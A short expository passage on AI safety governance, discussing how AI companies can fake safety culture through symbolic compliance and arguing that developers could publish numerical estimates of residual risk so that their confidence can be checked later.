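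A company that knows the signs can imitate those that take little effort. Kroll and colleagues call this symbolic compliance and warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. Appointing an official critic may not help either, because in experiments a devil's advocate has had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. A cancelled release or an objection that stopped a test is harder to fake. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors look beyond written policies and ask whether people in the company actively search for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident.

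A company could also publish a numerical estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions. The MIRI essay from December 2025 reported no known case of a major AI developer doing so. Anthropic has since published ratings in words, but readers cannot tell whether its change from "very low" to "low" meant that the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Even a rough figure would make it easier to check later whether the company had been overconfident.
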